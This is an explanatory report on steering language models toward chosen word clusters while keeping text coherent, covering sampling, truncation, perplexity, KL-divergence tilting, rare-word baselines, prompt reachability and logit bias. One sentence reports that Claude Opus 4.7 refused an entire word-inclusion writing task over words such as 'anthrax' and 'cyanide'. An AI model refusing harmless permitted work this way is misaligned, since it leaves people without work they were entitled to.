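# Steering a language model toward chosen groups of words while keeping its text coherent

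## How a language model chooses words and what steering changes

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. It writes by repeating this calculation and adding one item at a time. Steering is any intervention in this process that makes a chosen group of words, called the target cluster, more or less frequent. The group might be cooking terms, words of joy, or phrases that readers recognise as machine prose.

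An intervention can deliver the words and still spoil the text. Take the prompt "The train was late, so Mara sat on the bench and thought about the", followed by three invented continuations. Without steering, the model might go on:

> letter in her coat pocket. She had read it twice and still could not decide whether to answer.

With a moderate push toward cooking words:

> soup she had left on the stove. Her sister would have turned it down by now, or salted it again, which was worse.

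With a push that is far too strong:

> soup simmer the butter, simmer the garlic, simmer the simmer and stir the simmer butter simmer simmer simmer.

In the second passage, Mara is still on her bench, waiting for a train and thinking about soup. The third passage contains more cooking words than the second, so anyone who judged steering by counting target words would rank it first.

Most often, writers want such control to keep the text to a topic or style. Others want to correct skewed associations. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that a model exposed repeatedly to sentences like "The professor said that he" might learn to associate professors only with male pronouns. Much recent work instead tries to remove verbal tics, which Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define as recurrent expressions or patterns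 only weakly tied to what the passage needs. Researchers who think they have found the part of a model's internal state that represents cooking can also test this by strengthening it and checking whether cooking words follow.

### From text to probabilities

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, but words in other languages are split into more tokens. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. A target word may therefore be several tokens long, and a model can begin writing it but complete a different word.

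Each token enters the model as a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the list, with each layer using the output of the one before it and information from earlier tokens in the text. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers, and each activation is 16,384 numbers long, according to the textbook's chapter *Transformers*. Activations change with every text, but the layers always compute them using the same weights, which are numbers set during training.

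After the last layer the model takes the final activation of the most recent token and compares it with a stored list for every token in the vocabulary, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Each sum is a logit, the raw score of one candidate for the next position. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

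$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only five, with these invented logits after "thought about the":

| Token | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.463 |
| journey | 1.5 | 4.482 | 0.281 |
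| weather | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.170 |
| soup | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.063 |
| oven | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.023 |
| Total | | 15.957 | 1.000 |

Each probability is the number in the third column divided by 15.957. The two cooking tokens have a combined probability of 0.086. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all five would not change the last column. Raising a single logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds by e, about 2.7, whatever the other logits are.

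### Sampling and truncation

The model must then choose one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "letter". Jurafsky and Martin say that practitioners avoid it with large models because the text comes out generic and often repetitive. The usual method is sampling, a random draw in which each token's chance equals its probability. In the example, about one draw in twelve would give a cooking word. The model then appends the drawn token to the text and runs the calculation again. This matters for steering because one "soup" makes "stove" and "salted" more likely later, even without further steering.

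Plain sampling can damage a text because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, which together come up often. If these tokens hold 1 percent of the probability at every step, a 200-token passage will contain at least one with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.87. That token then becomes part of the context for everything after it.

One remedy is to divide every logit by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax. At T = 0.5 the probability of "letter" rises from 0.46 to 0.66 and the combined probability of the cooking tokens falls to 0.014. At T = 2 their combined probability rises to 0.20, but only because every unlikely token becomes more probable. Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, so it cannot by itself favour soup over weather.

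The other remedy is truncation, which discards the weaker candidates and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The set shrinks where one continuation is obvious and grows where many would do. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson and Koller, 2023) gave a theoretical reason why truncation works. Discarding every token below a probability threshold can guarantee that each sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of text, though it also discards some legitimate tokens.

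Truncation can remove the target words. With k = 3 or p = 0.9, the example keeps only "letter", "journey" and "weather", so the chance of a cooking word drops from 0.086 to zero. With p = 0.95, it keeps "soup" but removes "oven". Steering that adjusts the logits must therefore come before truncation, which may remove every target word.

### What makes the text good, and two numbers that help to check it

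A text is fluent if each sentence is grammatical and natural, and coherent if the whole makes sense, stays on its subject and answers the prompt. A text can easily be fluent without being coherent. In one sample that Holtzman and colleagues printed, a passage about stranded whales drifts, in passable news prose, to the shrinking size of petrels. The third continuation above is neither fluent nor coherent.

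Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/n}$$

where each factor is one over the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Comparisons are only safe between models that split text into tokens in the same way.

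Worthless, repetitive text can have a lower perplexity than a sensible sentence, so low perplexity is not proof of good writing. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "simmer simmer simmer simmer" the probabilities 0.05, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, because each repetition makes the next more predictable. The product is 0.0257 and the perplexity is 2.5. Four tokens of a sensible sentence might have probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, which gives a perplexity of 7.6.

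This happened on a large scale with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
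| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

They also found that, for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, each repetition raised the probability of another. Strong steering can plausibly start this feedback loop by inserting the same few words until the model's own probabilities are enough to keep the repetition going. GPT-2 is small and old, so its failure rates are a poor guide to those of present models, but newer models can still repeat themselves. Wu and colleagues report that the Chinese company Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model on September 22, 2026, and three days later replaced it with a version that repeated itself less.

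Holtzman and colleagues proposed that good text should have a perplexity close to that of human writing. A large difference from human perplexity is a useful warning sign, but a close match does not prove that the text is good. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) describes a sampling procedure designed to produce bad text with the same perplexity as human text.

KL divergence answers a different question, namely how far an intervention has moved the model's probabilities. If p is the distribution before steering and q the distribution after it,

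$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The divergence is measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and is zero only when the probabilities have not changed. In the five-token example, adding 2 to the logits of "soup" and "oven" raises the cooking share from 0.086 to 0.41, with a divergence of 0.38 nats. Adding 6 instead raises the share to 0.97, with a divergence of 2.28 nats. These are simple cases of an exponential tilt, which multiplies each probability by e raised to a constant times a score, then rescales the probabilities.

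A share of 0.97 would do no harm at one well-chosen position, where "soup" replaces "letter" and the sentence still makes sense. At every position, it would ruin the text, because it leaves almost no room for "the", "had" or "she". The result would be roughly the third continuation. So the divergence measures how strong the steering is, but whether the text stays coherent at that strength depends on where the steering is applied.

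### The four places to intervene

Someone who wants a model to use more cooking words can intervene at four points. They can change the prompt, which gives the model different tokens to read and so changes its activations but not its weights. They can raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, which are their scores just before the softmax. They can change the activations, the lists of numbers passed between layers, often by adding a steering vector, which is a direction that makes a concept more or less present in the output. They can also change the weights by training the model further, so that the new tendency is there whatever the prompt.

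### The preferences a model already has

The unsteered model, meaning the model before any of these interventions, already favours some words over others, and its training history determines which.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. A model with only this training, called a pretrained-only or base model, continues whatever text it receives. Its preferences, such as always calling professors "he", come from the training text. Jurafsky and Martin list three further stages for a chat-trained model: training on instructions with suitable responses, training on pairs of responses where people or another model preferred one, and training on reasoning tasks with checkable answers.

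The later training stages add their own word preferences. Researchers have published lists of words that language models use more than people do, and *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that almost all of these words appear more often in the output of Llama Instruct, the chat-trained version, than in Llama Base's. Human evaluators in the study also favoured these words, so learning from human ratings is probably at least part of the cause.

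The habits can be extreme. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared word frequencies in 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Gemma-3-12b, a chat model from Google, with those in human text. The model used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often. That ratio is easily inflated because the name almost never appears in the human text, but the model also used the word sequence "heart hammered ribs" (ignoring small words such as "against") at 1,192 times the human rate. Related models shared many of these habits, while unrelated models had different ones, so a list of overused words and phrases made for one model may not suit another.

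*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces one such preference to a reward used in training. OpenAI's models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. The reward was meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT then offered, but it scored answers with creature words above answers without them in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. Responses with that personality made up 2.5 percent of the total but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, roughly 78 times as many per response as the rest. The habit also spread to responses where nobody had selected the personality.

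OpenAI's remedies used two of the four places, the weights and the prompt. To change the weights, it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI relied on the prompt in Codex, its coding tool. Willison (2026) published the wording, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's query.

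Chat training also narrows the range of what a model writes. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) followed one model from its base version through three later stages of training and found that its fiction lost variety in theme, emotion and style. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) summarises research showing that a higher temperature does not solve this, and cites evidence that the chat format itself reduces variety. Anyone measuring how probable cooking words are before steering should therefore use the exact model version and prompt format they will use when steering.

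## Define the target words and calculate what is within reach

"More cooking words" is too vague a goal to steer toward. It doesn't specify which words count, whether every text should contain one, or how often the model already uses them. Once these are known, a short calculation gives the smallest change to the model's output that would meet the goal. The result can show that the goal requires almost no change, or that it is unachievable, before anyone chooses a method.

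### Turning a theme into a score

A score is a number φ(x) that a program computes for each finished text x. The simplest score is 1 if the text contains a particular word and 0 if it does not. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, steered GPT-2 with 17 scores. Nine checked for a single word, such as "Paris". Four checked for any word on a list, with separate lists for kitchens, fantasy, politics and computers. The other four used a classifier, a program that labels texts, to detect clickbait or a positive, very positive or very negative tone.

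A score based on a single word is exact but covers little of a theme. A list of words covers more, but a paragraph on the theme, such as one about a Sunday roast, can still contain none of them. A classifier may detect the theme in that paragraph, but its errors are harder to predict. When Khalifa and colleagues trained a model only to maximise a classifier's "very positive" score, the model produced "High quality performance high quality performance product", which the classifier rated as very positive.

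Some classifiers return a score instead of a yes or no, so the user must pick a cut-off. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) wanted stories with a negative opening and a happy ending. They accepted a story only if a sentiment classifier scored its last sentence above 0.98 out of 1. At that cut-off, their GPT-2 model succeeded about once in 200 attempts. A lower cut-off would have raised the success rate but allowed less happy endings.

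A search for the target word "knife" misses "knives", and a search for the letters "pan" also matches "company". It is safer to match whole words and list each form separately, such as "cook", "cooks", "cooked" and "cooking", with and without a capital letter.

Tokens are a poor substitute for words because some words are split into several tokens, and even a short word has variants. For example, "soup" with a space before it, "soup" without one and "Soup" are usually three different tokens. The score should therefore be calculated from the finished text, whatever the intervention acts on.

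Target words can also appear in senses unrelated to cooking, as when politicians stir up trouble, detectives grill suspects, or a text mentions the country Turkey. Checking the score is tedious, since someone has to read a hundred texts that it accepts and a hundred that it rejects, and count the errors.

### Every text, or half of them

Khalifa and colleagues call a target pointwise if it applies to each text, such as "every text must contain a cooking word", and distributional if it applies to a whole collection, such as "half of all texts should contain a cooking word". A reader can check only the pointwise kind on a single text. They set a distributional target for a GPT-2 model that they had trained on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4 percent of the biographies it generated were about women, and the target was 50 percent. Requiring a woman in every biography would have skewed the collection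 toward women instead.

For word choice, a share is often the more sensible target. A writer who wants a warmer tone seldom wants "joy" in every paragraph. For the overused phrases that Paech and colleagues counted, the natural goal is the rate at which people use them, which is low but usually above zero.

If a target requires every text to use words from the chosen group, a model can meet it by endlessly repeating one sentence that contains such a word. The target must therefore also require the output to stay otherwise as close as possible to what the unsteered model would write.

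### Measure the baseline first

The baseline is the share of unsteered texts that meet the score. Khalifa and colleagues reported it for their nine words in GPT-2, and the other two columns are calculated from it.

| Word | Share of texts | Texts per hit, on average | Texts for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0.007 | 143 | 430 |
| China | 0.004 | 250 | 750 |
| Canada | 0.002 | 500 | 1,500 |
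| amazing | 0.001 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| restaurant | 0.0006 | 1,667 | 5,000 |
| Paris | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Vampire | 0.00009 | 11,111 | 33,300 |
| Wikileaks | 0.00008 | 12,500 | 37,400 |
| amusing | 0.00006 | 16,667 | 49,900 |

If b is the baseline, the chance of at least one hit in n texts is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ, which reaches 95 percent when n is about 3/b. By the same rule, someone who finds no hits in 1,000 texts can conclude only that the baseline is probably below 3 in 1,000.

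A single hit also gives only a very rough estimate. The relative error is about one over the square root of the number of hits, so reducing it to 10 percent takes about 100 hits. Getting that many requires about 14,000 texts for "US" and 1.7 million for "amusing".

A baseline applies to one model and one length of text. Kim and colleagues found "amazing" in 0.23% of the 30-token passages that they drew from Gemma-2B, a small Google model. Ten such passages in a row would have a 2.3% chance of containing it if they were independent, but in a real text they are not, because words cluster. So the test texts should be the same length as the texts that will later be steered, and be generated with the same model version, prompt format, temperature and truncation.

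For rare words there is a cheaper way than drawing millions of texts. Importance sampling draws them from a model q that uses the word often, such as the same model with a prompt that asks for it, and then corrects for the substitution:

$$b = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\varphi(x)\,\frac{a(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

Here a(x) is the probability of text x under the unsteered model. If a text containing "amusing" is 5,000 times less probable under the unsteered model than under the prompted one, it counts as 1/5,000 of a hit. The estimate is inaccurate when q almost never produces some of the texts in which the unsteered model would use the word.

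In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) found that importance sampling beat plain sampling in small models. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and importance sampling often found no hits for the rarest targets and returned zero. Both papers estimate how often random inputs make a given token the model's top choice, so their methods apply better to words in sampled stories than their numerical results do.

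### The smallest change that meets a target

Let p(x) be the probability of a text after steering. (In the first section p stood for the probabilities before steering; from here on, that is a.) The task is to find the p closest to a, as measured by KL divergence, whose average score equals the target t:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{a(x)} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_x p(x)\varphi(x)=t,\quad \sum_x p(x)=1$$

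Attach a multiplier λ to the first condition and ν to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero:

$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{a(x)} + 1 - \lambda\varphi(x) - \nu = 0$$

Solving for p(x) gives

$$p(x) = \frac{a(x)\,e^{\lambda\varphi(x)}}{Z}$$

where Z rescales the total to one. This is the exponential tilt of the first section, applied to whole texts instead of single tokens. Khalifa and colleagues, who took the result from information theory, state that the solution is unique.

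With a 0-or-1 score, the tilt multiplies the weight of every text that contains the word by the same factor, e to the power λ, so the proportions among those texts do not change. If the unsteered model writes ten sensible passages about soup for every absurd one, the tilted model writes about soup more often but keeps the same ten-to-one ratio.

When a word is very rare, some of its few appearances may be sampling accidents in texts that had already gone wrong, and the tilt multiplies those too. It also multiplies errors in the score. Suppose a list of cooking words accepts 10 percent of texts, but a third of those are about other things, such as police grilling suspects or the economy of Turkey. Steering the share of accepted texts up to 99 percent would then leave 33 percent of all texts containing a word from the list without being about cooking.

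For a 0-or-1 score the multiplier and the cost both have simple formulas:

$$\lambda = \ln\frac{t}{1-t} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b} \qquad D_{KL} = t\ln\frac{t}{b} + (1-t)\ln\frac{1-t}{1-b}$$

Suppose the target is for 99 percent of texts to meet the score. If 90 percent of the unsteered model's texts already meet it, the odds must rise from 9 to 99, a factor of 11, so λ is ln 11, or about 2.4. The KL divergence from the unsteered model is then about 0.07 nats. If only 10 percent meet it, the odds must rise from 1/9 to 99, a factor of 891, so λ is about 6.8 and the divergence is about 2.2 nats, 31 times as large.

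| Baseline | Target | λ | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 2.40 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 99% | 6.79 | 2.22 |
| 10% | 50% | 2.20 | 0.51 |
| 0.7% ("US") | 50% | 4.95 | 1.79 |
| 0.7% ("US") | 100% | no finite value | 4.96 |
| 0.006% ("amusing") | 50% | 9.72 | 4.17 |
| 0.006% ("amusing") | 100% | no finite value | 9.72 |

In the rows with a 100 percent target, λ grows without limit and the probability of texts without the word falls to zero. The result is the unsteered model's distribution conditioned on the word appearing. Each text that contains the word has its old probability divided by b, so ln(p/a) is −ln b for all of them. The KL divergence from the unsteered model is therefore also −ln b, which is about 5.0 nats for "US" and 9.7 for "amusing".

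You can sample exactly from this distribution by drawing texts from the unsteered model and discarding them until one contains the word. Kim and colleagues use this procedure, rejection sampling, as the standard for an "every text must" target. It takes 143 draws on average for "US" and 16,667 for "amusing". The KL divergence from the unsteered model, in nats, is the natural logarithm of the average number of draws.

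Forbidding a word uses the same calculation with the score reversed, and it requires a shift of −ln(1 − b) nats. Keeping "US" out of every GPT-2 text would require a shift of 0.007 nats, about 1/700 of the shift needed to put it into every text.

These divergences are for a whole text, so each is the sum of the divergences at the text's positions, averaged over what the steered model writes. In the first section, adding 6 to the logits of "soup" and "oven" produced a divergence of 2.28 nats at one position. A similar change at all 200 positions of a text would add up to around 450 nats, while the ideal intervention gets "amusing" into every text with less than 10. A text can contain its target word and still read well because the ideal intervention changes the model's predictions very little at nearly every position.

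### When the score is a count

If two cooking words are better than one, the score can count them, but then no simple formula gives λ. Khalifa and colleagues draw a batch of texts from the unsteered model, weight each by e to the power λφ(x), and adjust λ until the weighted average score meets the target. For example, if 700 of 1,000 texts contain no cooking word, 200 contain one, 80 contain two and 20 contain three, the average is 0.42. Raising it to 1 takes a λ of 0.73, which multiplies a text's weight by 2.07 for each cooking word. The share of texts with no cooking words falls from 70 to 43 percent, the share with three rises from 2 to 11 percent, and the KL divergence from the unsteered model is 0.24 nats.

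If a word is rare, the batch may contain nothing to weight. For example, a batch of ten thousand GPT-2 texts is more likely than not to contain no instance of "amusing".

Counting also brings back the failure that opened this report. If the unsteered model writes "simmer" a hundred times in a row in one text out of ten trillion, or about e⁻³⁰, a λ of 0.73 multiplies that text's probability by e⁷³, and it then outweighs all ordinary texts together. The batch of 1,000 would not reveal the problem, since it would not contain such a text. Capping the count at two or three avoids the problem, and a presence score avoids it completely because the second "simmer" adds nothing to the score.

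### Why a model cannot simply write the ideal texts

The tilt assigns a probability to every finished text, but a language model writes one token at a time. For an "every text must" target, the right probability of the next token w is

$$p(w \mid \text{text so far}) = a(w \mid \text{text so far}) \times \frac{P(\text{hit} \mid \text{text so far}, w)}{P(\text{hit} \mid \text{text so far})}$$

where P(hit) is the chance that the unsteered model's finished text will contain a target word. Return to Mara on her bench, thinking about the "letter", "journey", "weather", "soup" or "oven". The two cooking tokens had a combined probability of 0.086. If the text has a 20 percent chance of mentioning cooking later on, whichever of the other tokens comes next, the formula raises the cooking share at this position to 0.32. If the text is nearly over and that chance is down to 1 percent, the share rises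 to 0.90. Once a cooking word has appeared, the ratio is 1 and the push stops. A constant push at every position does none of this.

A language model gives probabilities for the next token, but not the chance that a word will appear a hundred tokens later. Methods that look only at the current token can go wrong even when they enforce the rule perfectly. Suppose half of a model's reviews begin "Honestly, it was" and half "Happily, it was", and that the next word is "bad" in 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. If we discard every review with "bad", 90 percent of those left begin with "Happily". If we instead remove "bad" from the candidate words during generation, half of the reviews still begin with "Honestly, it was", and they all continue in ways the model originally chose only 10 percent of the time. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive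 Weighted Rejection Sampling* (O'Donnell, Lew and Vieira, 2025) describes this distortion as a general fault of token-by-token constraints, which can leave a text with no good continuation.

Kim and colleagues proved that no efficient repair works in general. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, there are models and constraints for which no efficient token-by-token model can match the conditioned distribution. Their proof uses texts that state a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, with a score that accepts only correct solutions. To generate those texts one token at a time, a model would have to determine which puzzles are solvable. Getting a model to mention soup is a much easier problem, so the theorem is less discouraging for word choice, but practical methods still only approximate the tilt.

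The same experiments show how far an approximation can be from exact conditioning. Kim and colleagues prompted Gemma-2B to include "amazing" and kept only the texts that did. Under exact conditioning the word appeared fairly evenly throughout the passages, but in the prompted texts it was heavily concentrated near the start. The prompted texts were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.488, compared with 0.365 under exact conditioning. Every text in both sets contained the word, so these differences showed only when the two sets were compared.

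### Where reweighting stops

Tilting multiplies a(x) by a factor, so if a(x) is zero, the tilted probability of x is also zero for every value of λ. A tilted model therefore can't write a text that the unsteered model never writes, and any model that did write it would have infinite KL divergence from the unsteered model.

The softmax never returns exactly zero, so every sequence of tokens has a nonzero probability before truncation. Truncation sets some of these probabilities to zero. In the five-token example, top-k sampling with k = 3 removed "soup" and "oven", and no reweighting of the surviving texts could bring them back at that position. An intervention that acts before truncation still can. For instance, a different prompt replaces a itself, and "soup" may then be the most probable token.

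### What a prompt can reach

In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines, the reachable set is the set of outputs that some permitted intervention can produce. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to prompts. Given a fixed piece of text, an output is reachable if some prompt placed before the text makes the model continue the text with that output. They usually limited the prompt to k tokens, and called a model k-ε controllable on a dataset if at most a fraction ε of the desired outputs were unreachable within that limit.

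Researchers took 5,000 Wikipedia snippets, each 8 to 32 tokens long, and searched by computer for prompts that would make the model's top choice the token that actually came next in the text. With at most 10 prompt tokens, they succeeded more than 97 percent of the time with each of three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. When the targets were the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely, they succeeded at least 85 percent of the time. They also drew targets evenly from the whole vocabulary, from the most likely token to the least likely. For Falcon-7b, the search reached 46 percent of these targets, and prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the top choice. Among the targets the search reached, unlikely tokens did not need longer prompts than likely ones.

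This is consistent with the calculation that rare words require a large shift in the distribution. That calculation applies a tilt while keeping the prompt fixed, and measures how far the distribution must move. The prompt search does not penalize movement, and a four-token prompt may change everything else about the text. The search could also use meaningless strings of tokens as prompts. The figures are lower limits, since a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists.

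These figures also cover only one token under greedy decoding. Getting "soup" as the next token does not guarantee a coherent sentence after it, because the model must write the rest with the odd prompt still in its context. Thirty tokens may also each be reachable with a different prompt while no single prompt yields all thirty in order. Most passages must in fact be out of reach of short prompts. Falcon has 65,536 tokens, or 2¹⁶, so there are about 2¹⁶⁰ prompts of up to 10 tokens and 2⁴⁸⁰ passages of 30. With greedy decoding each prompt gives one passage, so at most about one passage in 2³²⁰ is reachable from a given text. Nearly all of the unreachable passages are gibberish, but the count does not show how many are coherent.

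In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) proposed a definition that excludes gibberish. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting point leads the model to it with probability close to 1 in a finite number of steps. This is stricter about probability, since a sentence that turns up once in 17,000 attempts no longer qualifies, but looser about coverage, since only meaningful sentences count. They define these as sentences that could be assembled from pieces of text found on the internet. They argue that a well-trained chatbot satisfies the definition, but they postulate that suitable prompting can lead to any meaning, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Bhargava and colleagues object that the restriction to meaningful sentences makes the theory hard to use in practice. A model that satisfied the definition might also not meet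 a practitioner's needs, since a string of meaningful sentences can still wander off the subject.

Someone who wants cooking words can accept any coherent text that contains one, so what matters is which scores a set of prompts can reach. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find this out by sampling. For a yes-or-no score, such as whether a text mentions cooking, 368 texts are enough to observe, with 95 percent confidence, any outcome that the prompts produce at least 1 percent of the time. If none of the 368 mentions cooking, the prompts are the wrong tool, or at best a very weak one.

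They tried this on formality, which a classifier scored from 0 to 1. They asked three small chat models for stories at a given level of formality, then, over up to five turns of dialogue, told them how far off they had been. A level counted as controllable if the model could reach it from at least 90 percent of the conversation openings. With instructions alone, none of the models covered the full range. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did so by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not.

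It is easier for a model to reach a given level at some point than to hit it on request. Without examples, even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random output. Control improved with size, so these results may well understate what the largest current models can do. Cheng and colleagues also warn that their guarantees hold only for the prompts, openings and scorer used in the test.

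The reachable set also depends on the kind of intervention. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that altering a model's activations almost surely puts it in an internal state that no prompt can produce. The resulting text may still be reachable by prompting, because many internal states lead to the same next token. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) shows that, in principle, a model can be made to output any sentence by feeding it the right lists of numbers. A prompt, however, can supply only the lists that belong to real tokens.

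Activation steering does not yet have a calculation comparable to the one for the tilt. In *When control meets large language models*, a review of the field, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) note that activation steering lacks a formal theory of reachability and that steering methods in general have no guarantees of success. Experiments are still needed to find out how far a steering vector can push a given model toward cooking and how that affects the prose.

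## Steer with prompts and with changes to word scores

The easiest way to get more cooking words is to ask for them in the prompt. This needs no access to logits, activations or weights, so it works with any chat service. It also tends to keep the text coherent, because the model still draws every token from its own probabilities. But a prompt has no numerical setting for the strength of the steering, and it doesn't guarantee that the words will appear. Changing the logits provides such a setting but can make the text less coherent.

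### Ask for the words

A request can name the theme, list the words or point to examples. For the story about Mara on her bench, the three versions might read:

> Continue the story, and let Mara's thoughts turn to cooking.

> Continue the story. Use two or three of these words where they fit: soup, stove, garlic, simmer, oven, ladle.

> Continue the story in the style of the two passages below, in which someone thinks about food.

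Naming the theme in the prompt is suitable when a classifier scores the text, while listing words is better when the score is based on a word list. The phrases "two or three" and "where they fit" make the model less likely to put all six words in one sentence. Examples show how often to use the words, which is hard to explain in an instruction, but the model may also copy their plots and names.

Explaining a request in more detail can make a model much more likely to follow it. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models acted as English tutors and had to use a given construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in -ing. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, used the construction in 39 percent of its replies with a basic prompt and in 78 percent with a prompt that explained the construction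 and gave examples.

Models can now easily include a short list of required words. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, followed an instruction to include given keywords 98 percent of the time. Long lists used to be much harder. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 required words. When given 500 words, the best model included 68 percent of them. Most failures were omissions, but models sometimes used a different form of a required word, such as "accountable" instead of "accountability". With lists of 150 to 200 words, models missed words near the end of the list more often than words near the start.

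Newer models have a much higher limit. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, from Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026 and found that some new models included all 500 words. When given 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of them.

A report can contain every required word and still read badly, so Jaroslawicz and colleagues had another model grade the reports for coherence. Most models' scores declined little or not at all as the lists grew, but OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini fell below the score set for a plausible report. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. Word lists can also trigger refusals. Certain combinations made Claude Opus 4.7 refuse the whole task, so Arize had to remove words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide".

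When a prompt asks for three cooking words, other rules in the prompt are a bigger obstacle than the length of the list. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models up to 12 constraints together, including word counts, paragraph counts and banned letters. The models did well on the rule to include certain words, following it 80.1 percent of the time. But when given eight constraints, they satisfied all eight only 5.7 percent of the time. Planning before writing did not help, and allowing five attempts at each text only let the models handle one or two more constraints before performance collapsed.

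The request also has less effect as a conversation gets longer. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a test with dialogues of up to 20 turns. In that test, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models fulfilled by 22.3 percentage points. Repeating the word list in the latest message is an easy precaution.

A program can check each text for the target words and prompt the model again if they are missing. If each attempt independently has a 90 percent chance of success, three attempts will all fail in about one case in 1,000. This is rejection sampling from the prompted model, so the accepted texts keep that model's tendencies. Kim and colleagues found, for example, a tendency to use the required word near the start.

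Prompts can lower quality too. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* that adding a written format instruction made small models slightly worse at answering the underlying request. The formality tests by Cheng and colleagues also suggest that a prompt asking for "1.4 times as much cooking" is unlikely to produce that amount.

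### Add a bias to the logits

Logit bias uses a number, δ, instead of a written request. The user lists the target tokens. At each step, the model calculates its logits as usual, and a program adds δ to the logit of each listed token before the softmax, truncation and random draw.

Adding δ to a logit multiplies that token's weight in the softmax by e to the power δ. If the target cluster had a total probability of m, its weight becomes me^δ, while the weight of everything else stays at 1 − m. Rescaling the total to one gives the new probability:

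$$m' = \frac{m\,e^{\delta}}{1 - m + m\,e^{\delta}}$$

| Probability before | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 4 | δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 5.3% | 13% | 53% | 89% |
| 40% | 64% | 83% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 96% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 99.97% |

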